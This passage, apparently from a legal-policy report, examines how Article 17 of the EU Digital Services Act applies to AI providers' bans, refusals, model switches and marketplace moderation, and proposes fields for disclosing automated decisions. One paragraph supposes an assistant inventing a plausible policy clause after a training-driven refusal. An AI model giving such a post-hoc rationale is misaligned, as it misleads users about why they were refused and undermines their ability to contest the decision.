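The table applies the conditions of Article 17 to six decisions, assuming that the provider counts as a hosting service for the chats, files and assistants it stores for users.

| Event | Does it concern information the user provided? | Is it a listed restriction? | Is the ground illegality or a breach of terms? | Must the provider give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
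| Account closed | Yes, if the reason is what the user typed or uploaded | Yes | Yes, for prohibited content | Yes, for prohibited content |
| Shared chat taken down | Yes, at least the prompts | Yes, disabled access | Yes, if OpenAI is enforcing its rules or the law | Yes |
| User-built assistant removed from the store | Yes | Yes, reduced visibility or removal | Yes, if OpenAI is enforcing its rules or the law | Yes, and a database entry |
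| Refusal | The prompt is the user's, the missing answer is not | Ordinarily no | Sometimes | Ordinarily no |
| Model switch | As for a refusal | Doubtful, unless it lasts | Only for suspected misuse | Ordinarily no |
| Source left out of a search answer | Only if the publisher asked the service to store it | Possibly, as reduced visibility | Only if the provider blocks it as illegal or against its rules | Probably not |

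Whether Article 17 requires reasons for closing an account depends on why it was closed. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated breaches of the company's usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. OpenAI also deactivates accounts whose owners fail an identity check or share them improperly. A user banned for prompts about making weapons clearly has a right to reasons under Article 17, because the ban concerns information the user provided. A ban for living in an unsupported country does not concern such information, even on Husovec's broad reading, which extends the duty to illegal or prohibited conduct. That user therefore has no clear right to reasons, despite also losing everything in the account.

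OpenAI can remove a custom GPT from the store, limit access to its creator, or bar it from the store's home page. The first two measures clearly restrict its visibility. Barring it from the home page is also a restriction if OpenAI does so because of a breach, but never choosing to feature a custom GPT is not.

A refusal usually doesn't require a statement of reasons because nothing happens to the user's information. The prompt stays in the chat, and the user can send another. One could call the refusal a partial suspension of the service, and OpenAI's reporting uses that category broadly, counting even warnings to users as suspensions. But then every answer that omitted something the user wanted would also be a suspension. It is also uncertain whether a refusal meets the condition about grounds. A filter that blocks a prompt under the usage policy applies a rule, but a model that declines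 because of its training may do so without anyone having decided that the prompt broke the provider's terms. The case for a statement is stronger when the provider ends the whole conversation, which OpenAI sometimes does over concerns about violence.

Switching models for a single answer has the same weakness as a refusal. But if the provider locks a subscriber out of its best model for a month because of earlier prompts, it has withdrawn part of the service over information that the user provided. This looks like a partial suspension under Article 17(1), even if the provider calls it something else.

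When ChatGPT's search excludes a source, the person affected is the website's publisher, who may never have used ChatGPT. Publishers can use technical settings to tell OpenAI whether they want to appear in its search results, but permission to index a page is weak evidence of a request to store it. If search engines nevertheless count as hosting services for the sites they index, as Husovec considers possible, a blocked publisher would have a claim to a statement of reasons. A publisher that ranked too low to appear would have no such claim, because low relevance is not a breach of terms.

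Such a publisher might also have trouble finding out whom to ask. Anthropic reports that its outside search provider blocks some web addresses at Anthropic's direction. OpenAI's sidebar of additional sources partly follows the rankings of outside search providers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how its choice of citations affects publishers' visibility. That would show regulators how publishers fare as a group, but no individual publisher would learn why its page was missing.

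### Decisions about what the system produces or does

Article 17 was written for cases where a company interferes with something a user has put on its service. People who use an AI assistant more often object that it would not write or do something. The missing answer was never the user's information, so the provider has not removed, hidden or demoted anything of theirs. Article 17 therefore gives a right to reasons to someone whose old shared chat is taken down, but not to a nurse who cannot get an answer about a dangerous drug dose, even though the nurse may suffer more.

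Even if a court held that every prompt is hosted information, that alone would not bring a chatbot's refusal under Article 17. The refusal would leave the prompt untouched, and the user would still have to show that it imposed one of the restrictions the article lists.

The same problem is more serious with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software and services. If an agent posts an advertisement through its user's marketplace account and the marketplace removes it, Article 17 applies because the user provided the information, with the agent as a tool. The marketplace must send the user a statement of reasons, but if the agent also manages the user's inbox, the user may never read it. If the agent's own provider stops it halfway through booking a trip, however, Article 17 does not cover the interruption, just as it does not cover a refusal, unless the provider also suspends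 the service or account. The user may have paid for a flight and have no hotel, yet have no right to reasons under this article.

Businesses also use agents to deal with their customers. When a shop's agent refuses a refund, the shop is not restricting information it hosts for the customer, so Article 17 does not apply and the customer has to rely on consumer law or the data protection rules on automated decisions. A social network that uses an agent to remove posts must still give reasons.

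A statement of reasons may also fail to reach everyone affected when an AI provider cuts off a business because one of its customers entered prohibited prompts. The provider's contract is with the business, so the statement would normally go to the business. All the customers who lost the service, including the one who entered the prompts, would depend on the business to tell them.

### What AI providers tell users now

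OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, states that after enforcement action the company "may notify you with details and reasons for our decision". Where Article 17 applies, OpenAI must notify the user if it has their contact details. The wording might be cautious because the page addresses users worldwide, but the page makes no firmer promise for the EU.

OpenAI tells users whose accounts it has closed to appeal through a link in the closure email, and offers a separate form for those who cannot open the email. Its help page lists general reasons for closing accounts, such as "Deceptive behavior and scams" and "Other inappropriate or illegal content". A notice that contained only one of these labels would not meet Article 17.

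OpenAI's published list of enforcement actions includes account limits, warnings, blocked sharing, blocked search results, restrictions on custom GPTs and removed forum posts. It does not include refusals or model switches. Anthropic lists the training that shapes Claude's refusals among protections for parts of its service that the Act does not cover, and its overview does not mention model switches. The companies' documents thus make roughly the same distinction as the table above. They describe formal notices and appeals for accounts and shared material, but no comparable procedure for decisions within a conversation. A user whose request is refused has to rely mainly on whatever explanation the assistant gives.

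Anthropic publishes the most informative figures on appeals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Reversals rose from about 3% of appeals to about 11%, which could be due to more mistaken bans or more generous reviewers. Fewer than 4% of banned users appealed in either period, so the number of reversals is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong.

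The reports under the Digital Services Act are narrower. In its first report, for 2024, OpenAI said it based all its own-initiative moderation on its terms and conditions. An automated system warned users and could remove custom GPTs, while human reviewers usually confirmed the violations that led to account closures and also handled appeals. OpenAI's report for 2025 uses the Commission's standard template, as does Anthropic's for May to December 2025. Anthropic remarks that the template is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". Because the template sorts removals by type of content, companies can use it to report blocked links, but it has no obvious place for answers that the model never wrote.

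Neither OpenAI's 2025 cover letter nor Anthropic's overview mentions Article 17 or submissions to the public database, though the companies may still be making submissions. Anthropic says its EU user numbers are "well below" 45 million, which keeps it from being designated but does not affect either duty. For Anthropic, the question is whether any part of Claude.ai makes users' information public.

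OpenAI has a weaker argument that it owes no entries. It runs a public store of user-built assistants and removes some of them for breaking its rules. In its 2025 letter, it also accepts complaints under an article that binds only online platforms. If the store is an online platform, Article 24(5) requires OpenAI to submit an entry for each of those removals.

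## Writing reasons specific enough to contest

A platform that tells a user only "your content broke our rules" leaves them no better able to object. Article 17 requires more than this, but neither the Act nor any official guidance specifies how much more.

### What the four items demand

Items (a), (b), (d) and (e) of Article 17(3) together cover the measure, the facts, the rule and why the content falls under that rule. The statement has to give the exact measure taken, because a user would contest a week's demotion in Germany differently from a permanent removal across the EU.

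On the other three, GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2025) draws on two German legal commentaries. GFF, the Berlin civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, filed the complaint with the Irish regulator. On the commentaries' reading, a platform must identify the restricted item and say which aspect of it is objectionable. It must also cite the exact provision, which matters when a company spreads its terms over many policies, and connect the provision to the item. Standard text about "violations of the terms of service" is not enough. GFF had an interest in a strict reading, but Article 17's wording supports it, since items (d) and (e) each require both a reference to the ground and an explanation.

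Article 17(4) requires the explanation to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, object that this phrase has no benchmark, so platforms decide the level of detail themselves. They are right about the phrase, but Article 17(4) also requires that the user reasonably be able to use the available routes of redress. A drafter can apply this test by asking whether the recipient could write a complaint that answers the reason given rather than a general protest. Australian law is more concrete. The independent researcher Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, cites a 1901 statute under which an authority that owes written reasons must state its findings on the important points of fact and name the material they are based on. A similar requirement would improve a rule for AI decisions with little added burden.

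The Amsterdam District Court rejected X's messages to Danny Mekić as inadequate. In an automatic reply, X told him that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". In a later email, it described its automated mechanisms for analysing posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation, and added that these can lead to temporary restrictions. These statements would have been equally true of any other user.

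The letter from X's lawyers finally identified the post. It gave no end date for the restriction, but the court tolerated this because Mekić could infer that the restriction was over by the date of the letter. The judgment is a good guide to when an explanation gives too little information, but it is little help in deciding how fully a platform must explain a breach, since X had by then accepted that the post broke no rule.

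### One listing, two statements

Suppose someone lists a second-hand phone on an online marketplace. An automated check flags the phone as a suspected counterfeit, and the marketplace removes the listing. The table compares a generic statement of reasons with an adequate one. Both are invented, and neither includes the required information on automation and redress.

| Part of the statement | Generic version | Adequate version | What the seller can now dispute |
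|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | "We have taken action on your listing." | "On 3 November 2026 we removed your listing 'Used phone, 128 GB, blue' in all EU countries. The removal has no end date." | Whether a permanent removal in every country goes too far |
| Facts | "We found a violation." | "Photo 3 shows a model number on a blue back cover. The manufacturer never sold this model in blue. Your price is €90, and similar used phones sell here for about €300. Nobody reported the listing." | Whether the marketplace misread the number, and whether a cracked screen explains the price |
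| Rule | "Our terms and conditions." | "Section 4.2 of our Counterfeit Goods Policy prohibits goods that carry a brand without the brand owner's permission." | Whether the rule covers a genuine phone with a replacement part |
| Why the listing falls under the rule | "Your listing is incompatible with our terms." | "The colour suggests that the manufacturer did not make this phone, and the low price supports this. We have not examined the phone itself." | The inference from the colour, for example with a receipt for a new back cover |

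Perhaps a repair shop replaced the phone's cracked cover with a blue one. A seller who receives the adequate version would know to look for the repair receipt, while one who receives the generic version can only insist that the phone is genuine.

A seller could not contest a score in the same way. From "Our system rated your listing 94% likely to be counterfeit", the seller learns the result of the check but no fact about the phone that they could dispute with evidence.

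The marketplace could instead have treated the listing as illegal under trade mark law. It would then have had to cite that law and explain the infringement. If the brand owner had reported the listing, the statement would usually have had to name the owner too, because some defences depend on who claims which rights, as Husovec explains.

Specific reasons also help dishonest sellers. A counterfeiter who receives the adequate version will learn to photograph the phone from the front. The words "under the given circumstances" leave some room for this concern, so the marketplace could withhold its price threshold and the other signals it checks. It could not reasonably withhold the colour of the cover, because an honest seller would then not know what to contest.

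### What platforms write

GFF attached to its complaint one published Facebook entry for each of thirteen categories of violation, from self-harm to intellectual property. In each, Meta cited section 3.2 of its terms and gave as its required explanation only that the content was incompatible with that ground. Section 3.2 covers anything "unlawful, misleading, discriminatory, or fraudulent". It also incorporates the Community Standards, the advertising policies and the commerce policy, each with its own long list of prohibitions.

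Meta could have given a more precise reason because it had already written more precise rules. Its standard on violence and incitement, for example, lists threats that could lead to death separately from offers to commit violence for hire. If the reviewer or classifier had applied a specific line of the standard, Meta could have cited that line without further analysis. GFF also cites an analysis by the magazine *Der Spiegel*, which found that Meta gave a general breach of platform rules as the main reason for 92.8% of Facebook decisions in the last quarter of 2024. GFF brought a parallel complaint on behalf of an Instagram user and another about YouTube, in which it again alleges generic explanations.

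Facebook may tell affected users more than it publishes in these public entries. Systematic evidence about the notices users receive is scarce, and much of it comes from lawsuits. In a case before LG Düsseldorf, a German regional court, Facebook had notified the owner of a page with about 4,000 followers that the account's activity had broken the Community Standards. The owner could find no breach and could only guess that a still from a film was the cause. CAIDP's *National Court Decision on Facebook* describes a German ruling that Meta abused its dominant position by blocking an association's account without a clear and immediate justification. The court relied on competition law and cited the Digital Services Act in support.

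Audits cover more companies but test something narrower. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the reports on 23 very large services. In 43% of them, auditors gave a negative opinion on Article 16(5), which requires services to tell people who report content what was decided and how they can seek redress. Across all duties, only 6% of opinions were negative. Large companies evidently find it hard to send decision notices on time and with the right information. But these results concern notices to the people who reported content, not to those who posted it, and they do not measure how specific the reasons were.

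### Ten questions for a decision record

Brandes offers a more general test for judging a statement. On this test, a decision record is sufficient if it is true and if someone who sees nothing beyond it and the material it refers to is able to explain the decision, work out how far anyone may rely on it, re-derive it or see why nobody can, and challenge it.

Brandes argues that all ten questions are needed because a record that leaves any one of them unanswered fails for at least one of the four uses. Brandes then checked the format of the Commission's public database and 25 real entries against the questions. The last column shows how many entries fully answered each question, with the count from a stricter reading in brackets where it differs.

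| Question | Needed to | Database format | Full answers in 25 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | In part | 7 (1) |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | Not at all | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | In full | 7 (1) |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | In full | 25 |
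| Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | In full | 7 (1) |
| What was the result, where and for how long? | All four | In full | 25 |
| What does the decision not establish? | Bound | In part | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | Not at all | 1 (0) |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | Re-derive | Not at all | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Not at all | 0 |

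The format answers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. Not every gap is a breach of the Act. Article 17 does not require a platform to admit that a case was doubtful or to explain how to repeat the decision. It does require the statement sent to the user to include information on redress, which the database omits. The question about conditions is worded abstractly, but the answer can show a user how to end a restriction without contesting it. In one entry, a platform told a host that updating some registration information would allow them to offer short-term stays again.

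The real entries contain much less than the format allows. Eighteen of the 25 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. Fifteen of these restated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not identify what in the item fell under it. Brandes had predicted in the study's protocol that most entries would fully explain why the item fell under the rule.

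On the stricter reading, the number of entries without an explanation rises to 24. The six additional entries gave a reason narrower than the stated ground but no detail about the item itself. One was for a photograph rejected for a "Photo Quality Issue", and another was for an item restricted "because it contains pre-owned products". Neither reading quite fits Article 17. A seller can contest the reason about pre-owned products by showing that the goods are new, but "Photo Quality Issue" does not specify whether the picture was blurred, dark or too small. Only one entry satisfied both readings. In it, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension requested but did not use.

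To draw the sample, Brandes shuffled the database's 396 platforms and took the first entry listed for 2 November 2026 from each until there were 25, with two replacements from later that month. A small marketplace therefore counts as much as Reddit, and 18 out of 25 is not an estimate for the billions of entries in the database. A language model graded the entries and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent human coder did. The stricter reading emerged only after the first 13 entries. The grades for the format also depend on one person's judgment. Brandes raised three of them on reflection, and the original version had two full answers instead of four. Most importantly, Brandes examined only the public entries, which contain no personal data, and not the notices that users received, which may have been more specific.

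### A filled field and a useful answer

One platform in the sample entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Software that checks for empty fields accepts this. Brandes therefore separates conformance, which software can check, from adequacy, which a person has to judge. A record conforms if it has the required fields, they contain something, and they do not contradict each other. It is adequate only if the contents are specific enough to use.

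Brandes tested this distinction on a format Brandes had designed for decision records. Of 164 copies with one deliberate defect each, the format's basic validation rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, including those with blank explanations. Since Brandes chose the defects, these numbers do not measure how often validation fails in practice. The format's own five example records provide more persuasive, if less flattering, evidence. They passed even the stricter checks Brandes had added, yet all five contained the same stock text on how to challenge the decision, whether the decision concerned a data label or a piece of software.

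Neither the software nor the reader can judge a record's fidelity, meaning whether it is true. Brandes rewrote one record so that a disputed decision appeared unanimous, and the altered record passed every check and read well. The merits of the decision, meaning whether it was right, are a separate question. EU courts also separate reasons from merits when they review public bodies, treating a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect whether or not the decision itself was lawful.

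In the phone example, the generic statement conforms because every field contains a sentence. The adequate version could still be false if the check had reacted to something else, and finding that out would require a log. It could also be true while the decision was wrong, for example if the phone had merely been repaired. A good statement is most useful in this last case because the seller can see the mistaken inference and correct it.

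Regulators can't have people read billions of statements, but they can use software to compare them. Brandes points out that template text is easy to flag across a set of records, though no generic check can detect it in a single record. A rule for AI decisions could require providers to report how many of their explanations were identical. This would have exposed the Facebook entries at once, but a provider could avoid detection by inserting the user's file name into otherwise identical text.

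### Why finer categories are not finer reasons

The public database also classifies each decision under one of seventeen categories, such as animal welfare or scams. If those categories matched platforms' rules closely, a category might at least suggest which rule the platform had applied. To test how closely they match, Ranucci and colleagues collected 447 English policy documents from 31 very large services and split them into passages. They gave GPT-4.1 20 worked examples and had it assign each passage any categories it covered, which produced 6,225 assignments.

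The model's measured accuracy was low. One of the researchers, who had no formal legal training, labelled 75 passages by hand without seeing the model's answers. Only about 30% of the categories the model had assigned to these passages matched the hand labels, and the model found about 43% of the categories the researcher had marked. It is unclear from the study whether the mismatch was due to the model, the researcher or overlapping categories. The study's percentages for different types of service are even less reliable, since the paper gives both 17.5% and 20.5% for the share of marketplace assignments that concern unsafe products.

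The study compares categories with rules and does not examine individual statements, so it does not recover a more specific reason for any decision. Its best evidence is the published list of categories. The catch-all "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" has sub-categories for nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, all of which overlap with more specific categories. Any breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so a platform that picks the catch-all is not wrong. Fourteen of the seventeen categories name a type of harmful or illegal content, and none fits a seller who failed an identity check.

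Ranucci and colleagues conclude that the format may encourage vague reporting. This is plausible, but they rely too heavily on the finding that 99.8% of restrictions were based on platforms' own terms. The ground of a decision and its category are separate fields, so a platform can report a breach of its terms and still choose a specific category. The format also does not explain Facebook's entries, in which Meta chose a specific category but left the free text generic.

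They propose adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule (harm-based, commercial, procedural or about eligibility), adding values for each type of service, requiring platforms to use fields that are now optional, and defining sub-categories more clearly. The field for the kind of rule would suit AI providers, which close accounts over location and identity as well as content. But even with a perfect category, the phone seller would learn only that the problem was counterfeiting, not that it was the blue cover.

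According to Ranucci and colleagues, Eßer and Spanakis matched TikTok's statements to the most relevant clauses of its terms, annotated 100 of them, and found that both the statements and the clauses were often broad. Such matching can help a user find a rule that might apply, but it can't establish which rule the platform did apply, so the platform still needs to record the rule when it makes the decision.

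### Refusals and account closures under a broad policy

An AI provider's usage policy may be as broad as Meta's section 3.2, with prohibitions on "harmful" or "deceptive" use that cover thousands of different requests. Citing such a rule barely narrows down the reason for a decision, so the facts and the explanation have to supply more of the detail.

A provider that closes a subscriber's account for deception should say more than "you violated our usage policy." It might write: "On 4 and 6 November you asked for forty product reviews in the voices of different customers. Our policy prohibits fake reviews. You also asked for a schedule for posting the reviews under separate names, so we concluded that you meant to publish them." The subscriber can reply that the reviews were test data for a spam filter, or that someone else had used the account. If the provider's reviewers or classifiers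 apply an internal definition narrower than the published rule, the explanation should include that definition, because it decided the case.

After an account is closed, the user may no longer be able to open the conversations in question. A list of dates would then be useless, so the statement has to describe or quote enough of the material for the user to recognise it. For a pattern over several months, a few representative examples with the total number of instances and the period would usually be enough.

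A refusal, which Article 17 ordinarily does not cover, needs much less text because the user can reply to it immediately. If a nurse asks an assistant how much of a drug would be fatal and it answers "I can't help with that", the nurse has to guess whether the drug, the dose or the wording caused the refusal. An adequate reason would be that the assistant will not give a lethal amount because the provider restricts information that could be used for self-harm and nothing in the question indicated a clinical purpose. The nurse can then explain the situation or ask for the maximum safe dose. When a request is about making a weapon, the provider has good reason to name only the subject and the rule, and to withhold the detail that would have got the request through.

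Some refusals come from a model's training, without anyone having applied a particular clause of the policy. The assistant could easily present the best-fitting clause as the reason. That explanation would look adequate, and the user could even contest it, but the assistant would have composed it after the refusal. It is better for the provider to disclose that it cannot identify a specific rule than to have the assistant supply one.

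## Stating what automation did

A seller whose listing is removed by mistake will argue differently depending on whether a person or software made the mistake. If a moderator misread a photo, the seller needs another person to look at it. If software misread it, the software has probably removed other sellers' listings for the same reason, and restoring one listing won't correct it. Under Article 17(3)(c), the statement of reasons is meant to give the seller this information.

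### The two questions in Article 17(3)(c)

Article 17 requires a statement of reasons to give "information on the use made of automated means in taking the decision", including whether such means found the content. The Act does not define "automated means", so the term covers simple keyword filters as well as large language models.

Services have to disclose their use of automation only "where applicable". If a statement doesn't mention automation, the user cannot tell whether people did all the work or the service left the information out. A rule for AI decisions should require organizations to state whether or not they used automation.

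Platforms must report on automation in every entry they submit to the public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical manual for submitting entries, has two mandatory fields for this. One is a yes-or-no field for automated detection. The other records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The manual doesn't define "partially automated", and a note beside one of its sample error messages wrongly describes the three-value field as accepting only "Yes" or "No".

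*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) quotes the Commission's supplementary notes, which define "fully automated" as meaning that "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention". "Partially" therefore covers everything between that and a decision made without any automation. But Trujillo and colleagues found no definition of the decision process. People choose a model's training data, set its threshold and check its accuracy. If those steps count as part of the process, hardly any decision is fully automated. Meta, whose transparency reports describe heavy use of full automation, marked no Facebook or Instagram decision as fully automated in the database's first 100 days.

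Trujillo and colleagues propose counting human involvement only when a person dealt with the particular post, account or group. Under this test, if nobody reviewed a post before the platform removed it, the decision was fully automated, however many people helped build the software. They would also give the detection field the same three values. Their test is easier to apply than the Commission's because a platform can look up whether anyone opened an item. But if a moderator clicked "approve" without looking, the decision would still count as only partially automated.

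The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, sets a stricter test. Under its *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?*, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and services should assess that involvement at each stage of moderation.

### Different processes behind the same value

The table shows four ways in which a marketplace might restrict a seller suspected of offering counterfeits.

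| What happened | Value the marketplace could defend | What the seller would want to contest |
|---|---|---|
| A moderator approved the software's recommendation after three seconds | Partially automated, or fully if only meaningful involvement counts | Whether the moderator opened the photos |
| Software removed the listing, and moderators check one removal in a hundred but did not check this one | Fully automated, or partially if sample checks belong to the decision process | Whether the software recognises repaired phones |
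| A moderator once ruled that a photo showed a counterfeit, and software removed every listing with the same photo | Either | Whether the earlier ruling was right and fits this phone |
| A moderator found a breach, and software counted it as the seller's third and suspended the account | Partially automated | The earlier breaches, or the way the software counted them |

A moderator who spends three seconds on each recommendation can approve 1,200 an hour. Brandes cites the legal scholar Cobbe, who notes that the law may need a way for a named decision-maker to show that they did not simply adopt a system's output. Time spent is weak evidence of this, since a moderator can recognise an obvious fake at a glance or leave a difficult case open during a break. A record of what the moderator saw and whether they could choose a different result is more informative.

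Sample checks help the marketplace estimate how often its software is wrong. They don't protect a seller whose listing was not in the sample, so "partially automated" would be misleading here.

Applying an earlier ruling to copies is often sensible, because it spares moderators from reviewing the same picture thousands of times and treats sellers alike. But a mistaken ruling then affects every copy, and the same photo can appear in a different context, such as a warning to buyers about fakes. The seller needs to know about the earlier ruling, because a complaint about one copy could justify reopening the ruling for all of them.

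The choice between "fully" and "partially" can also affect the user's legal rights. In an analysis of the Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment, De Cooman argues that effective human oversight of an individual decision before it takes effect replaces the GDPR's right to information with the AI Act's right to an explanation. On this view, the person would learn what role the system played but not the logic behind its output. A company that wants to keep that logic private therefore has a reason to overstate its staff's involvement.

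The AI Act's right to an explanation covers how far the system contributed to the decision, according to *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025). The phrase "partially automated" does not specify the extent of that contribution, which may still be large. *When is a decision automated?* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm assessed risk but did not take the decisions. Thousands of families fell into debt after accusations that followed its assessments, and the government resigned in 2021.

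### What eight large platforms reported

*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million entries that eight very large platforms submitted between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. The last column of the table divides the paper's counts by the platforms' reported monthly users.

| Platform | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries per 1,000 monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
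| TikTok | 235.1 million | 53.6% | 1,881 |
| Facebook | 95.8 million | 21.8% | 370 |
| Pinterest | 72.7 million | 16.6% | 586 |
| YouTube | 22.1 million | 5.0% | 53 |
| Instagram | 11.2 million | 2.6% | 43 |
| Snapchat | 1.4 million | 0.3% | 14 |
| X | 608,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| LinkedIn | 49,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The paper concludes that platforms enforced the "vast majority" of decisions automatically, but gives no overall percentage. TikTok relied heavily on automated detection, while YouTube combined it with more manual review. X reported that people had found all the moderated content and made every decision about it on the day it was posted, but its own transparency reports contradict this.

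Platforms applied 99.13% of the restrictions throughout the EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, though about half of all entries left out Iceland. Only TikTok, YouTube and X reported noticeable differences between countries. Germany had the most single-country restrictions (588,000), followed by France (432,000) and Italy (323,000). These narrower restrictions were more likely to follow a report from outside the platform and to involve manual work.

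Papaevangelou and Votta associate automation with uniform enforcement, but platforms' own terms probably explain much of the uniformity. Platforms based nearly all restrictions on those terms, which are largely the same in every country. A human moderator applying them would usually remove a post everywhere too.

They also found that automated decisions came faster. For TikTok restrictions specific to France, where manual detection was common, the median delay exceeded 30 days, and some of YouTube's medians exceeded 100 days. This correlation is poor evidence that human reviewers are slow, because the database has no field for the date on which the platform found the content, so researchers can only measure the delay from the date of posting. If someone reports a three-month-old video and a moderator removes it within an hour, the entry shows a delay of three months.

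None of the eight platforms reported the language of the content, although the database has an optional field for it. This prevented Papaevangelou and Votta from testing whether automation works differently in languages with fewer speakers. It might, since platforms employ far more moderators for some languages than for others. TikTok, for example, reported 687 French-speaking moderators and 167 Dutch-speaking ones.

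### Why the 43% figure is hard to interpret

In early September 2026, the European Commission reported on the database's front page that 43% of decisions were fully automated. That is about 1.6 billion of the 3.8 billion entries from 367 platforms over 180 days. The other 57% include partially automated decisions, so people did not necessarily make them alone.

The figure does not show that automation has declined since Papaevangelou and Votta found that the "vast majority" of decisions involved automation. They studied eight social media platforms, whereas the newer figure includes marketplaces and hundreds of smaller services. It also counts only decisions that platforms reported as fully automated.

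A few platforms also file most of the statements. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, by Maynard, uses the Commission's monthly totals to build a searchable version of the data. Google Shopping files hundreds of millions of entries a month, the large majority of the total, and the 60 largest filers together account for about 99.97%. Maynard warns that almost any total across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping.

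Suppose one marketplace files 60 of every 100 entries and marks 10 of them as fully automated, while the other platforms together file 40 and mark 33. Overall, 43% of entries are marked as fully automated. If the marketplace's lawyers then decide that sample checks don't count as human intervention, it might mark 50 of its 60 entries as fully automated. The overall figure would rise to 83% even though no platform had changed how it moderates. Anyone citing the percentage should therefore give it for each platform, or at least show how much the largest one contributes.

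### What the two fields leave out

These fields do not show which system or version the platform used, what task it performed, what score it gave or what threshold applied. They also do not include the system's known error rate or who could have overruled it. A platform could add these details voluntarily, since the field for facts allows 5,000 characters. Brandes graded the question "Who or what decided?" as fully answered in all 25 sampled entries, but an answer can satisfy that question without identifying the software.

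Services publish error indicators only in their six-monthly or yearly transparency reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) makes these reports due within two months of the end of each period. The template for the reports also requires a description of the automated tools, their purposes and any safeguards.

When the marketplace removed the phone listing on 3 November 2026, its latest report would have covered January to June 2026 if it was a very large marketplace, or ended with December 2025 if it was an ordinary one. Either way, the report that includes November is due by the end of February 2027, and it need not give a separate error rate for the version of the counterfeit check that removed this listing.

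A requirement to disclose an "error rate" also has to define the term. Suppose a marketplace's check scans a million listings, of which 10,000 are counterfeit. It catches 9,000 of the counterfeits and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine listings. The marketplace could truthfully report an error rate of about 1%, the share of all listings it misjudged, or about 52%, the share of flagged listings that are genuine. A seller whose listing was removed needs the second figure, because it shows how often decisions like this one are wrong.

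### Fields for an AI decision

The table lists seven proposed fields to replace the two in the database, with example entries for the phone listing, where software acted alone. A provider could complete the fields even if its model's decisions cannot be explained, because they describe how the provider used the model.

| Field | Entry for the phone listing | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
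| What software did at each stage | It found the listing, judged it counterfeit and removed it | Replaces "fully" and "partially" with facts | Harder to count across millions of entries |
| What a person did before the decision | Nobody looked at the listing | Reveals quick approvals and missing review | Services may add token reviews to look better |
| System and version | Counterfeit check, version 7.2 | Helps find everyone affected by a faulty version | Means little to most sellers |
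| Task and information used | Judge from photos, text and price whether the phone is counterfeit | Shows what the check could not consider, such as a repair receipt | A vague description could fit any check |
| Score and threshold | 94 out of 100, with removal from 90 | Shows how close the case was | Helps counterfeiters test the limit and suggests false precision |
| Known error rate | 80 mistakes in a random sample of 1,000 removals by version 7.2 | Shows how often such removals are wrong | Costs money and may not hold for repaired phones |
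| Who can overrule the result | A moderator on the counterfeit team | Shows that somebody has the power to correct it | Worth little if that person never looks at complaints |

The seller should receive all of these except the score and threshold. The version number is of little use to the seller, but it is easy to include and would let a complaints body or journalist notice that many complaints concern the same version. In the last field, providers should name a role rather than a person, because moderators who remove counterfeits may face threats.

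The score and threshold belong in the decision log, where a regulator can examine them, rather than in the statement sent to the seller. Disclosing that a score of 90 leads to removal would help a counterfeiter work out, by posting many variants of a listing, what escapes the check. An honest seller could do little with either number. A rejected loan applicant has a stronger claim to both, since they show whether correcting a wrongly recorded debt could have changed the result.

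The error rate will probably be the most contested field. Measuring it requires a provider to pay people to review a random sample, and a new version of a system has no record yet. Disclosing the rate also gives every recipient a reason to complain, including counterfeiters whose listings were correctly removed. These are good reasons to let small providers use larger categories or longer periods, and to allow "not yet measured" for a new version. They don't justify omitting the field, because a provider that has never measured how often its automated removals are wrong should have to tell the people affected.

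The notice could state these fields in a few sentences: "Our counterfeit check, version 7.2, found your listing and removed it. Nobody looked at the listing before the removal. The check uses photos, text and price, but not repair receipts. In a random sample of 1,000 removals by this version, our reviewers found 80 mistakes. A moderator on our counterfeit team can restore your listing." The seller now knows that nobody has looked at the evidence yet and that a repair receipt would be new information.

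### When nearly every decision involves AI

A notice that reads only "AI was used" is informative as long as many decisions don't involve AI. If 99 notices in 100 include that statement, readers could have guessed it. In information theory, a flag equally likely to be on or off provides one bit, while one that is on 99% of the time provides about 0.08 bits on average.

The automation flag would always be on for an AI assistant's refusals, and users would learn nothing from it because they already know they are talking to an AI system. They would learn more from being told whether the assistant declined or a separate filter blocked the request. If a filter blocked it, rewording the request for the assistant may be pointless, and the provider should be able to name the rule the filter enforces. If the assistant declined, the user may only need to explain their purpose. A notice of a model switch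 should identify the new model or mode and state whether a classifier or a person ordered the switch, because "AI was used" would be true both before and after it.

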